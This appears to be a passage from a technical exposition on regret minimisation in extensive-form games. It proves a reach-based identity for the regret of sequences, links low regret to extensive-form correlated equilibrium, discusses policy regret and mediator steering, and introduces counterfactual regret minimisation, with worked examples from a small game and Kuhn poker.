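Celli and colleagues prove the following for every round $t$, every information set $I$ of player $i$ and every plan $\hat\pi_i$:

$$\sum_{z \in Z(I)} p_c(z)\, u_i(z)\, \Bigl( \rho^{(\hat\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^t)}_{I\to z} - \rho^{\pi^t}_{I\to z} \Bigr) = V_I^t(\hat\pi_i) - V_I^t(\pi_i^t).$$

It is enough to show that the continuation value of any single plan $\pi_i$ is a sum over end positions,

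$$V_I^t(\pi_i) = \sum_{z \in Z(I)} \rho_{I\to z}^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^t)}\, p_c(z)\, u_i(z), \qquad (*)$$

because subtracting this equation for $\pi_i^t$ from the same equation for $\hat\pi_i$ gives the identity.

Write $a$ for the action $\pi_i(I)$. Putting the definition of the immediate payoff into the recursion gives

$$V_I^t(\pi_i) = \sum_{z \in \tilde Z(I,a)} o_z(\pi_{-i}^t)\, p_c(z)\, u_i(z) + \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} V_J^t(\pi_i).$$

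Suppose first that player $i$ never acts again after $I$. Then the second sum is empty, and the first runs over all end positions that follow $a$. The player's own reach term is 1 at these end positions and 0 at those that follow other actions. So $(*)$ holds at the player's last information sets.

Now take an information set $I$ higher up, and suppose that $(*)$ already holds at every $J$ in $C(I,a)$. Each $V_J^t(\pi_i)$ is then a sum over the end positions below $J$, with reach terms that start at $J$. We need to check that every end position below $I$ enters the total with the right factor:

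- If $z$ follows an action other than $a$, it appears in neither sum, and its reach term from $I$ is indeed 0.
- If $z$ follows $a$ and player $i$ does not act in between, it appears once, in the first sum, and its own reach term is 1.
- If $z$ follows $a$ and lies below a later information set $J$, it appears in the sum for $J$ with the factor $\rho_{J\to z}^{\pi_i}$. This equals $\rho_{I\to z}^{\pi_i}$, because the plan has already made the right move at $I$.

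Under perfect recall, the path to $z$ passes through at most one information set in $C(I,a)$, so the total never includes the payoff at $z$ twice. Repeating the step up to the player's first decision proves $(*)$ everywhere.

In the small game, action $a$ has no immediate end positions, so $V_I(ad) = 0 + V_J(ad)$ against R. At $J$ the plan picks $d$, which leaves the end positions $(a,\text{L},d)$ and $(a,\text{R},d)$. Only the second is possible against R, so the value is 2.

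The starting point of the reach terms matters for the proof. The April 2020 preprint by Celli and colleagues stated the identity with reach terms that start at the root. That version holds for plans that lead to $I$, but not for all plans. In round 4 of the example, $V_J^4(bc) = 3$, but $bc$ leads from the root to no end position below $J$, so the sum would be 0. Their theorem still holds because the regret of a sequence involves only plans that lead to $I$. In the version published later that year, the reach terms start at $I$ and the identity holds for every plan.

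### Separating the player's part from the rest

Both reach terms in the identity contain the same indicator for the opponents, so it factors out together with the chance probability and the payoff. The difference in continuation value becomes

$$\sum_{z \in Z(I)} w^t(z)\, \bigl( \rho^{\hat\pi_i}_{I\to z} - \rho^{\pi_i^t}_{I\to z} \bigr), \qquad \text{where} \quad w^t(z) = o_z(\pi_{-i}^t)\, p_c(z)\, u_i(z).$$

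The weight $w^t(z)$ does not depend on anything player $i$ does. The bracket depends only on player $i$'s two plans and can be 1, 0 or −1. An end position therefore counts only if one of the plans leads to it and the other does not.

Kuhn poker has ten end positions below the information set where player 1 holds the Queen, five for each card player 2 may hold. Let player 2 again bet or call with the King and check or fold with the Jack. These plans rule out five of the ten. Compare betting at once with checking and then folding to a bet. Betting leads to a fold by the Jack (payoff 1) and a call by the King (payoff −2), while checking and folding leads to a showdown with the Jack (payoff 1) and a loss of the ante to the King (payoff −1). The difference is

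$$\tfrac16 \bigl( 1 - 2 - 1 + 1 \bigr) = -\tfrac16,$$

which agrees with the values of $-1/6$ and 0 that the recursion gave. The fifth end position that player 2 allows, a call by player 1 after the King bets, drops out because neither plan leads there.

The sum includes only end positions below $I$. If the plan used in round $t$ leads to $I$ and we change it only at $I$ and below, the changed plan makes the same moves on every path that avoids $I$, so those paths contribute the same amount to the expected payoff as before. The difference in continuation values therefore equals the full difference in the expected payoff of the game. If the plan does not lead to $I$, these two differences can be unequal, as they are at $J$ in round 4, but the indicator $m_\sigma^t$ removes such rounds from the regret.

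Summing the identity over the rounds gives the regret of $\sigma = (I,a)$ in terms of reach. It is the largest value that any plan $\hat\pi_i$ leading to $I$ gives to

$$\sum_{t=1}^T m_\sigma^t \sum_{z \in Z(I)} w^t(z)\, \bigl( \rho^{\hat\pi_i}_{I\to z} - \rho^{\pi_i^t}_{I\to z} \bigr).$$

In their 2021 article, Farina and colleagues derive the same expression by starting from the payoff of the whole game. They write each plan as a realisation plan of 0s and 1s and compare this payoff before and after the change. The entries for sequences outside the part of the tree that starts at $I$ cancel, and the plan's entry at $\sigma$ takes the place of $m_\sigma^t$. The expression depends on the round only through the plans that the players used, which later makes it possible to turn the sum over rounds into a statement about equilibrium.

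### The example, end position by end position

Take $\sigma = (I,a)$ and the alternative $ad$. In round 1, player 1 used $ac$ and player 2 used R. All five end positions of the game lie below $I$:

| End position | Payoff | Allowed by R | Reach under $ad$ | Reach under $ac$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a,\text{L},c)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a,\text{L},d)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
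| $(a,\text{R},c)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a,\text{R},d)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

R allows the end position $b$ because player 2 has no move on the path to it. Changing the plan from $ac$ to $ad$ replaces $(a,\text{R},c)$ with $(a,\text{R},d)$ and gains 2. Without the column for player 2, the second row would contribute −3 and the total would be −1. The plan $ad$ would then look worse than $ac$ because of a payoff that player 1 could not have received in that round.

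Round 2 is identical and adds another 2. In round 3 player 1 already used $ad$, so every difference is 0. Round 4 does not count because player 1 chose $b$. The total is $2 + 2 + 0 = 4$, the regret found earlier.

The separation also saves work when there are many alternatives to compare, because one total for each $z$ replaces the record of past rounds, however many there are. Player 2 chose R, R and L in the three rounds that count. The weights $w^t(z)$ over these rounds sum to 3 for $b$, 3 for $(a,\text{L},c)$, 0 for $(a,\text{L},d)$, 0 for $(a,\text{R},c)$ and 4 for $(a,\text{R},d)$. An alternative earns the sum of the totals it reaches, so $b$ earns 3, $ac$ earns $3+0$ and $ad$ earns $0+4$.

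### Randomised strategies

For a randomised strategy, the reach term becomes the probability that player $i$ makes all the required moves from $I$ to $z$. A realisation plan $x$ contains it as a ratio. Let $\sigma(z)$ be the player's sequence leading to $z$, and $\sigma(I)$ the sequence leading to $I$. Then

$$\rho_{I\to z}^{x} = \frac{x(\sigma(z))}{x(\sigma(I))}.$$

The numerator is the product of the player's action probabilities from the root to $z$, and the denominator is the same product from the root to $I$, so the division cancels the moves before $I$. The opponents' indicator becomes the product of their realisation weights for the sequences leading to $z$. This product needs no division because the opponents' part of the term starts at the root.

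Take the realisation plan used earlier, with $x(I,a) = 0.6$, $x(J,c) = 0.15$ and $x(J,d) = 0.45$, against an even mixture of L and R. From $J$, the reach terms are $0.15/0.6 = 0.25$ for the end positions after $c$ and $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$ for those after $d$. The continuation value at $J$ is

$$0.25 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 3 + 0.75 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1.125.$$

Always playing $c$ there would be worth 1.5. The identity gives the difference directly as $(1 - 0.25)\cdot 1.5 + (0 - 0.75) \cdot 1 = 0.375$.

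This reach term conditions only on the player's own moves. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses a reach probability that conditions on the game having reached a particular node, whoever made the moves. To value a decision this way, a player also needs beliefs, which assign a probability to each node in the information set. The continuation value doesn't require beliefs because its weights already include the probabilities that the opponents' and chance's moves lead to each node.

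The ratio is undefined when $x(\sigma(I)) = 0$, meaning the player's own earlier moves never lead to $I$. A player who always picks $b$ has $x(I,a) = x(J,c) = 0$, so the reach term from $J$ to $(a,\text{L},c)$ would be $0/0$. No convention for $0/0$ can fix this, since $bc$ and $bd$ have the same realisation plan but are worth 3 and 0 at $J$ against L. Defining the reach term everywhere requires the action probabilities at each information set. Morrill and colleagues multiply only the probabilities of the actions between two points of the game, leaving out earlier ones.

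The regret of a sequence can do without the ratio for the strategy actually used, because a sequence that never comes up has no weight. With $w(z)$ for the payoff at $z$ times the chance probability and the opponents' realisation weights, the expected gain in one round from changing course at $\sigma = (I,a)$ is

$$x(\sigma) \sum_{z \in Z(I)} \rho_{I\to z}^{\hat\pi_i}\, w(z) \; - \sum_{z \in Z(I,a)} x(\sigma(z))\, w(z),$$

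where $Z(I,a)$ contains the end positions that follow $a$ at $I$. For $(I,a)$ and the alternative $ac$ this is $0.6 \cdot 1.5 - (0.15 \cdot 1.5 + 0.45 \cdot 1) = 0.225$. If $x(\sigma) = 0$, both parts are 0.

### A comparison in hindsight

The reach terms of the alternative plan are counterfactual. They describe how a past round would have ended if player $i$ had followed $\hat\pi_i$ from $I$ onwards and the opponents had kept their plans for that round. A plan covers every situation, so the opponents' moves can change in response to player $i$'s even though their plans stay fixed. In the Kuhn poker comparison, for example, player 2 with the King bets after a check and calls after a bet.

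Like external regret, the comparison leaves out any effect on later rounds. Morrill and colleagues therefore describe low regret as rationality in hindsight, rather than as choosing the best course for the future based on beliefs.

An opponent who reacts to player 1's past plans can make the gap large. Suppose in the small game player 2 picks R whenever player 1's last plan included $c$ at $J$, and L whenever it included $d$. If player 1 uses $ac$ in every round, player 2 picks R from the second round on and player 1 earns 0. The regret of $(I,a)$ grows by 2 per round, and the best alternative in hindsight is $ad$. But a player who had used $ad$ all along would have faced L and also earned 0. The best fixed plan is $b$, which earns 1 whatever player 2 does, even though it ranks below $ad$ in hindsight.

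Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, study policy regret, which accounts for such reactions. It compares what the player earned with what the best fixed action would have earned if the player had used it throughout and the opponent had responded to it. For the player stuck on $ac$, policy regret is about 1 per round, because always playing $b$ would have earned about that much more. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to games with several moves and hidden information, against an opponent who responds by a fixed rule to the learner's most recent policies.

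Low external regret and low policy regret can also be incompatible. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a player earns 1/2 for repeating an action played in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching away from it, and 0 if the last two actions differed. A player who never changes action earns 1/2 per round and has an external regret of 1/2 per round, since with the past fixed a switch would have earned 1 every time. With these exact payoffs, however, a player can keep both regrets low by repeating the cycle A, A, B, B, which earns 1 and 0 in turn, also averages 1/2, and has no external regret. Lowering the payoff for a switch to 0.9 fixes the example, because the cycle then averages only 0.45.

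An even more demanding benchmark can include strategies that respond to earlier rounds. Against the player 2 described above, alternating between $ac$ and $ad$ would earn 3 and 2 in turn. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a regret of this kind, in which the comparison strategy may vary over time and a change in one round affects all later ones. Its main example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who both minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, they each earn 0.6. Their external regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against a cooperating opponent would have earned more in each single round. Their regret under the new measure grows more slowly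 than the number of rounds.

Once the opponents react, the alternative plan and the actual plan face different play from them in later rounds, so the opponents' indicator is no longer common to both reach terms and can't be factored out. Liu and colleagues find that minimising their version of regret is a non-convex problem, and that no learner can keep this regret low in general without limits on how much the strategies depend on the past.

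Keeping the opponents fixed matters less when they change slowly. Arora and colleagues prove that if two players in a repeated matrix game both use stable learning rules with low external regret, they also have low policy regret. A rule is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves barely changes what the rule does next, and they show that common learning rules such as multiplicative weights are stable. Their theorem does not cover the regret of a sequence. The usual notions of equilibrium only require that no player gains by deviating while everyone else plays as before, so they don't depend on how opponents would react.

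## What low regret at every sequence guarantees

For games with perfect recall, *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defined an equilibrium in which an adviser tells the players what to do as the game goes along. Celli and colleagues proved that the regret of a sequence measures exactly how far past play is from such an equilibrium. If the adviser picked a past round at random and gave advice from that round's plans, the most any player could gain by disobeying when given one particular piece of advice would be the largest regret of any sequence, divided by the number of rounds.

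### Advice revealed move by move

Robert Aumann proposed the simpler version, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws one action for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently.

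In a game tree, the mediator draws a joint plan $\pi$ from a distribution $\mu$ before play begins, but keeps it secret. When play reaches an information set, the player who moves there learns only the action $\pi$ assigns to it. A player who disobeys gets no more advice, while the others still get theirs. If no player gains on average by disobeying at any point, $\mu$ is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, or EFCE.

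Delaying the advice can determine whether players obey it. Suppose that in the small game $b$ pays 2.5 instead of 1, and player 2 earns the same amount at every end position and so has no reason to disobey. The mediator draws $(ac,\text{L})$ with probability 0.6 and $(ad,\text{R})$ with probability 0.4. The advice $a$ gives player 1 no information about player 2's choice, because both plans contain it. Obeying throughout earns player 1 $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 2.6$, more than the 2.5 from $b$. At $J$, the advice is $c$ when player 2 has picked L and $d$ when player 2 has picked R, so obeying is best there too, and the distribution is an EFCE.

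It would fail if the mediator revealed the whole plan at the start. If player 1 received the plan $ad$, they would know that player 2 was going to pick R, expect a payoff of 2 from obeying, and choose $b$ instead. When players learn their whole plan in advance and still have no reason to disobey, the distribution is a normal-form correlated equilibrium. Every normal-form correlated equilibrium is also an EFCE, but the example shows that the reverse is false.

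### The equilibrium inequality

To check whether $\mu$ is an EFCE, we compare an obedient player with the trigger agent introduced earlier. The trigger is a sequence $\sigma = (I,a)$. Once the mediator recommends $a$ at $I$, the agent follows a plan drawn from a distribution $\hat\mu_i$ over player $i$'s plans that lead to $I$.

If everyone obeys, the game ends at $z$ with probability

$$q_\mu(z) = p_c(z) \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(z)} \mu(\pi),$$

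where $\Pi(z)$ is the set of joint plans in which every player makes the moves that lead to $z$. For an end position below $I$, the probability that the agent is triggered and then ends up at $z$ is

$$p^{\sigma}_{\mu,\hat\mu_i}(z) = p_c(z) \Bigl( \sum_{\pi:\, \pi_i \in \Pi_i(\sigma)} o_z(\pi_{-i})\, \mu(\pi) \Bigr) \Bigl( \sum_{\hat\pi_i} \rho_{I\to z}^{\hat\pi_i}\, \hat\mu_i(\hat\pi_i) \Bigr).$$

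The first bracket is the probability that the mediator's plan contains the trigger and that the opponents' plans allow $z$. The second is the probability that the agent's new plan leads to $z$. The two multiply because the agent draws the new plan without knowing what the mediator told the others.

Most of the agent's expected payoff is the same as the obedient player's:

- At end positions that do not lie below $I$, both have the probability $q_\mu(z)$.
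- At end positions that follow an action other than $a$ at $I$, the agent has the probability $q_\mu(z) + p^{\sigma}_{\mu,\hat\mu_i}(z)$. The agent either obeyed advice to take that action, or was advised to take $a$ and switched.
- At end positions that follow $a$ at $I$, the agent has only the probability $p^{\sigma}_{\mu,\hat\mu_i}(z)$, because anyone who gets there on the mediator's advice has set off the trigger.

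Subtracting the terms with $q_\mu(z)$ that both payoffs share leaves the condition for an EFCE. For every player $i$, every sequence $\sigma = (I,a)$ and every $\hat\mu_i$,

$$\sum_{z \in Z(I)} u_i(z)\, p^{\sigma}_{\mu,\hat\mu_i}(z) \;\le\; \sum_{z \in Z(I,a)} u_i(z)\, q_\mu(z).$$

The left side is what player $i$ earns by disobeying the advice $a$ at $I$, and the right side is what player $i$ earns by obeying it. Both sides are weighted by the probability of getting that advice, so a large loss after rare advice adds little to the difference between them.

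The equilibrium gap $\delta(\mu)$ is the largest amount by which the left side exceeds the right, over all players, sequences and distributions $\hat\mu_i$. It is never negative, because at a player's last decision the agent can choose the recommended action. A gap of 0 means $\mu$ is an EFCE, and a gap of at most $\epsilon$ makes it an $\epsilon$-EFCE.

Checking one trigger at a time is enough to recognise an exact equilibrium, because combining several triggers gains nothing if no single one does.

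### Past play as a mediator

In repeated play there is no mediator, but we can construct one from the history. Write the joint plan of each round on a card, shuffle the cards, draw one and reveal its advice move by move. This mediator's distribution is the empirical frequency of play $\bar\mu^T$. The theorem of Celli and colleagues gives its equilibrium gap:

$$\delta(\bar\mu^T) = \max_{i}\, \max_{\sigma}\, \frac{R_\sigma^T}{T}.$$

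The proof starts from the regret in reach terms, a sum over rounds in which each end position below $I$ counts with its reach under the alternative plan minus its reach under the plan used. A round enters this sum only through its joint plan, so all rounds with the same joint plan contribute the same amount. The joint plan $\pi$ occurred in $T\bar\mu^T(\pi)$ rounds, and it counts only if player $i$'s part belongs to $\Pi_i(\sigma)$. Grouping the rounds and dividing by $T$ gives

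$$\frac{R_\sigma^T}{T} = \max_{\hat\pi_i} \sum_{\pi:\, \pi_i \in \Pi_i(\sigma)} \bar\mu^T(\pi) \sum_{z \in Z(I)} o_z(\pi_{-i})\, p_c(z)\, u_i(z)\, \bigl( \rho_{I\to z}^{\hat\pi_i} - \rho_{I\to z}^{\pi_i} \bigr),$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ ranges over the plans that lead to $I$. The order of the rounds has now disappeared. The difference in the brackets splits the expression into a deviation part, with $\rho_{I\to z}^{\hat\pi_i}$, and an obedience part, with $\rho_{I\to z}^{\pi_i}$. The alternative plan $\hat\pi_i$ does not appear in the obedience part, so that part moves outside the maximum.

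Take the obedience part first. A plan in $\Pi_i(\sigma)$ chooses $a$ at $I$, so its reach term is 0 at every end position that follows another action. At an end position $z$ that follows $a$, the reach term is 1 exactly when the plan makes all of player $i$'s moves on the path to $z$. Every plan that makes those moves belongs to $\Pi_i(\sigma)$, because the path runs through $I$ and $a$. Adding up the frequencies of these joint plans and multiplying by $p_c(z)$ therefore gives $q_{\bar\mu^T}(z)$, and the obedience part is

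$$\sum_{z \in Z(I,a)} q_{\bar\mu^T}(z)\, u_i(z).$$

In the deviation part, the maximum runs over fixed plans, while a trigger agent may draw a plan from a distribution $\hat\mu_i$. This makes no difference, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its plans earn, and an average cannot exceed its largest element. We can therefore take the maximum over mixtures instead. Averaging the reach terms over $\hat\mu_i$ gives the second bracket in the formula for $p^{\sigma}_{\mu,\hat\mu_i}(z)$, and adding up the frequencies gives the first. The deviation part becomes

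$$\max_{\hat\mu_i} \sum_{z \in Z(I)} p^{\sigma}_{\bar\mu^T,\hat\mu_i}(z)\, u_i(z).$$

So $R_\sigma^T / T$ is the difference between the two sides of the equilibrium inequality for the best $\hat\mu_i$. Taking the maximum over sequences and players completes the proof.

Because the result is an equality, the gap tends to zero exactly when every regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Farina and colleagues give a learning rule whose regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability. The gap is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving this bound takes about four times as many rounds.

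### The gap in the example

In the four-round history, the mediator draws $(ac,\text{R})$ with probability 1/2 and $(ad,\text{L})$ and $(bc,\text{L})$ with probability 1/4 each. Player 1 can get four different pieces of advice, and the payoffs in the table are weighted by the probability of getting each one.

| Advice | Joint plans behind it | Obeying earns | Best alternative | It earns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
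| $a$ at $I$ | $(ac,\text{R})$, $(ad,\text{L})$ | 0 | $ad$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ at $I$ | $(bc,\text{L})$ | 1/4 | $ac$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $c$ at $J$ | $(ac,\text{R})$ | 0 | $d$ | 1 | 1 |
| $d$ at $J$ | $(ad,\text{L})$ | 0 | $c$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The gains are the regrets of 4, 2, 4 and 3 divided by the four rounds, and the gap for player 1 is 1. Player 1 can infer player 2's choice from the advice $c$, because the mediator recommends $c$ only together with R, and $c$ earns nothing against R.

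A gap of 1 limits only the gain from a single trigger. The combined switches gained 9 over the four rounds, or 2.25 per round.

The three-round cycle with zero external regret also fails the test. The regret of $(I,b)$ is 2 after three rounds, so the gap for player 1 is 2/3.

No EFCE of the small game ever recommends $b$, because the better of $ac$ and $ad$ earns at least 1.2 against any mixture of L and R. Disobeying a recommendation to play $b$ would therefore gain at least 0.2 each time. If player 1's largest regret is 0.01 per round, player 1 played $b$ in at most 5% of the rounds.

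### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem is about the whole history, and the last round may look nothing like an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins in the small game, and that in 25 rounds the players use $(ac,\text{L})$ four times, $(ac,\text{R})$ six times, $(ad,\text{L})$ six times and $(ad,\text{R})$ nine times. Player 1 earns 30 in total, and would also have earned 30 by always playing $ac$ or always playing $ad$. Player 2 picked L in 40% of the rounds with $c$ and 40% of those with $d$, which makes $c$ and $d$ equally good for player 1. Player 1 picked $c$ in 40% of the rounds with L and 40% of those with R, which makes L and R equally good for player 2. No sequence has positive regret, and the history is an exact EFCE. Yet in every round, one player would have gained by choosing differently. The frequencies may also keep drifting from one equilibrium to another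 as play continues, because the theorem guarantees only that they approach the set of EFCEs.

Low regret also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a Stag Hunt as a test case, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each earns 1 if both choose the stag and 0.6 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag earns 0 and the one hunting the hare earns 0.7. If both choose the hare in every round, neither has any regret, because a player who switched alone would have earned 0 instead of 0.6. Yet each earns 0.4 less per round than if both had chosen the stag.

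Finding the best equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. Computing an EFCE takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, although Celli and colleagues describe the known algorithm as mainly a theoretical tool. For two players without chance moves, the result of von Stengel and Forges also gives a linear program of polynomial size for finding the best EFCE. With chance moves or more than two players, finding the best one is NP-hard, so we can't expect an efficient learning rule to reach it in every game. Celli and colleagues ran their rule on Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids, with 100 different random seeds and judged the total payoffs to be "not too far" from the best possible. They also warn that an equilibrium with a high total payoff may reward only the players who have the most to gain.

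Every player's regret has to be low for the gap to be small, because the gap is a maximum over all players. If only player 1 uses a good learning rule, the history satisfies player 1's inequalities, but player 2 might still gain by disobeying. The four-round example doesn't specify player 2's payoffs, so player 1's gap of 1 is only a lower bound on the gap for the whole game.

Like external regret, the regret of a sequence depends on the opponents' full plans. Farina and colleagues assume that every player learns these plans after each round, and they leave learning from less information as an open question. If player 2 had planned R instead of L in round 4 of the example, the round would have ended in the same position, but the regret of $(I,b)$ would have been 1 instead of 2. An observer who knows the payoffs but sees only how each round ended therefore cannot compute the gap.

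### Learning the payoffs and steering the players

Yorulmaz and Başar show that an outside mediator can get around this problem by paying the players. The mediator knows the game tree and the chance probabilities but not the players' payoffs, and sees only the end position of each round. By offering payments that depend on the end position, the mediator can learn enough about the payoffs to evaluate the equilibrium inequalities, and can then steer the players towards the EFCE it prefers.

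The method needs strong assumptions about how the players learn. At the start of each round, the mediator gives each player a label called a context. Each player must learn separately for each context and have low external regret over the rounds with that context. The mediator must know a bound on this regret, of the form $C_i\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ rounds, to decide how long each test should last. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

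To test an action $a$ at an information set $I$, the mediator chooses a joint plan for the players. Every opponent is paid at least 2 for making the planned moves along the path of play, which is more than they could gain by deviating. The tested player is also paid for following the plan everywhere except at $I$, where any action is allowed, and gets a bonus $\Delta$ for choosing $a$. If the player usually chooses $a$, the bonus makes up for any disadvantage of that action, and if the player rarely chooses it, the bonus is too small. The bonus at which the player switches is the difference in continuation value between $a$ and the best action at $I$, given that play has reached $I$.

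Player 2 might still depart from the plan at information sets that play does not reach, where the mediator can't see it. These hidden choices affect Player 1's regret, which compares actual play with plans that would have reached those information sets. The mediator therefore pays the tested player an even larger amount whenever an opponent departs from the plan on the path of play. Hidden departures then cannot make an alternative plan look worse than it would be against obedient opponents.

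In the small game, we divide all payoffs by 3 to fit the range, and the mediator pays player 2 to play R. At $J$, player 1 earns 2/3 from $d$ and nothing from $c$, so $c$ is better once its bonus exceeds 2/3. At first, the mediator knows only that these payoffs differ by some amount between 0 and 1. It tries bonuses of 0.25 and 0.75 in separate blocks of rounds, each with new contexts. At 0.25, player 1 mostly plays $d$, which shows that the difference is at least about 0.22. At 0.75, $c$ is better by only 0.08, so the result may be unclear. Each pair of tests reduces the range to at most 25/32 of its previous width, so sixteen pairs are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.01.

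The mediator learns only differences between payoffs. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs would not change what the player does, so no test could detect it. It also would not change the equilibrium inequality, which compares two ways of playing on from the same point. If every estimated difference is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the estimated gap of any distribution over joint plans is off by at most $2\epsilon$ times the largest number of information sets any player has. In the small game, differences accurate to within 0.01 would give the gap to within 0.04.

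The number of rounds needed grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, and Yorulmaz and Başar prove that no method can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. The mediator has to repeat the tests for every action at every information set that each joint plan can reach, which makes 32 combinations in the small game and up to 98,304 in Kuhn poker, where the players have 4,096 joint plans. The number of rounds also grows as the probability of reaching an information set falls.

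After that, the mediator gives real advice in most rounds, drawing a joint plan from its current best estimate of the desired equilibrium and revealing it move by move. If all players obey, they get a small bonus. If someone disobeys, that player gets nothing, and those who obeyed get a large compensation. The mediator uses the remaining rounds, about 1,000 of the first 10,000, for more payoff tests to improve the estimate. The players don't need a learning rule for the regret of sequences here. Low external regret is enough because, with advice in the game, "obey until told $a$ at $I$, then switch" is one of the fixed strategies that players compare their results with.

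Over $T$ rounds, the distance between what the players do and what the mediator prescribes shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and so does the shortfall from the mediator's best EFCE. The average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$. These rates hold with high probability and leave out logarithmic factors. Halving the distance and the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many. Total payments still grow, roughly like $T^{7/8}$.

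These results don't conflict with the NP-hardness of finding the best EFCE. The rates describe how the errors shrink with the number of rounds in a fixed game, but the mediator must keep a probability for every joint plan, and the number of joint plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The experiments use small games. In the Stag Hunt, players using a standard learning rule began to obey the recommendations after a few updates, and the recommendations moved more slowly towards both players hunting the stag. In Kuhn poker, all three errors fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds after an initial phase. Yorulmaz and Başar say future work should relax the assumption of low regret within each context. A learner that pooled its experience from payoff tests and steering rounds would not satisfy it.

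## Counterfactual regret and information sets the player avoids

The regret of a sequence leaves out every round in which the player's own plan avoided the decision in question. Counterfactual regret, an older measure, includes those rounds. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced it to build a learning rule for poker games far too large for a table of plans. That rule, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), became the basis of many later poker programs.

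### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual utility of an information set $I$ is the player's expected payoff once play has reached $I$, if everyone continues with their current strategies. The counterfactual value of $I$ is this utility multiplied by the probability that the opponents' and chance's moves allow play to reach $I$. The product leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves.

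Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, has checked, and now faces a bet from player 2, who always bets with the King and bets with the Jack half the time. Chance and player 2 together lead to this point with probability $1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4$, and in two thirds of those cases player 2 holds the King. Calling is then worth $\tfrac23 \cdot (-2) + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 = -\tfrac23$ and folding is worth $-1$. Multiplying by $1/4$ gives the counterfactual values, $-1/6$ for calling and $-1/4$ for folding. These values don't depend on how often player 1 checks the Queen.

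When all players use plans, the counterfactual value is just the continuation value $V_I^t$ from the earlier sections.

### Immediate counterfactual regret

Let $\pi_i^t[I \to a]$ be the plan of round $t$ with only the action at $I$ replaced by $a$. The total gain from that replacement over all rounds is

$$r^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( V_I^t(\pi_i^t[I\to a]) - V_I^t(\pi_i^t) \bigr),$$

and the immediate counterfactual regret $R_{\text{cf}}^T(I)$ is the largest of these gains over the actions at $I$. Zinkevich and colleagues divide by the number of rounds, but totals are easier to compare with the regrets computed so far.

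For the four-round history the values are as follows.

| Round | Joint plan | $c$ at $J$ | $d$ at $J$ | Own choice at $J$ | $a$ at $I$ | $b$ at $I$ | Own choice at $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(ac,\text{R})$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $(ac,\text{R})$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | $(ad,\text{L})$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | $(bc,\text{L})$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

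All four rounds count at $J$ because player 2's plan allows play to reach $J$ in every round. The regret is $6-3=3$ at $J$ and $4-1=3$ at $I$.

The column for $a$ at $I$ depends on what player 1's plan would have done at $J$ in that round. With those choices, $a$ would have earned only 3 in total, so $b$ looks like the best action at $I$ even though the best fixed plan is $ac$. Counterfactual regret at each information set is calculated using the choices in the player's plan further down the tree, even when those choices are poor.

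### Local regrets bound external regret

The main theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues is that external regret never exceeds the sum of the positive local regrets:

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I} \max\bigl(0,\, R_{\text{cf}}^T(I)\bigr).$$

In the example the right side is $3+3=6$ and the external regret is 5.

The proof works upwards from the player's last decisions. Let $F^T(I)$ be the regret over everything from $I$ onwards, that is, the most that one fixed plan would have gained over all rounds in continuation value at $I$. Pick a first action $a$ for this fixed plan and change the actual play in two steps. Replacing only the action at $I$ gains $r^T(I,a)$. Then replacing the choices below $a$ changes nothing except the continuation values at the information sets in $C(I,a)$, where the player may act next. Under perfect recall the choices below one of these information sets do not restrict those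 below another, so the best replacement can be found separately for each. This gives

$$F^T(I) = \max_{a} \Bigl[\, r^T(I,a) + \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} F^T(J) \Bigr].$$

The bracket is at most $R_{\text{cf}}^T(I)$ plus the positive parts of all the $F^T(J)$ below $I$. Repeating this step down the tree replaces each $F^T(J)$ with local regrets and leaves only the sum in the theorem. If the player always starts at $I$, then $F^T(I)$ is the external regret. If there are several possible starting points, adding a dummy decision with a single action before them completes the argument.

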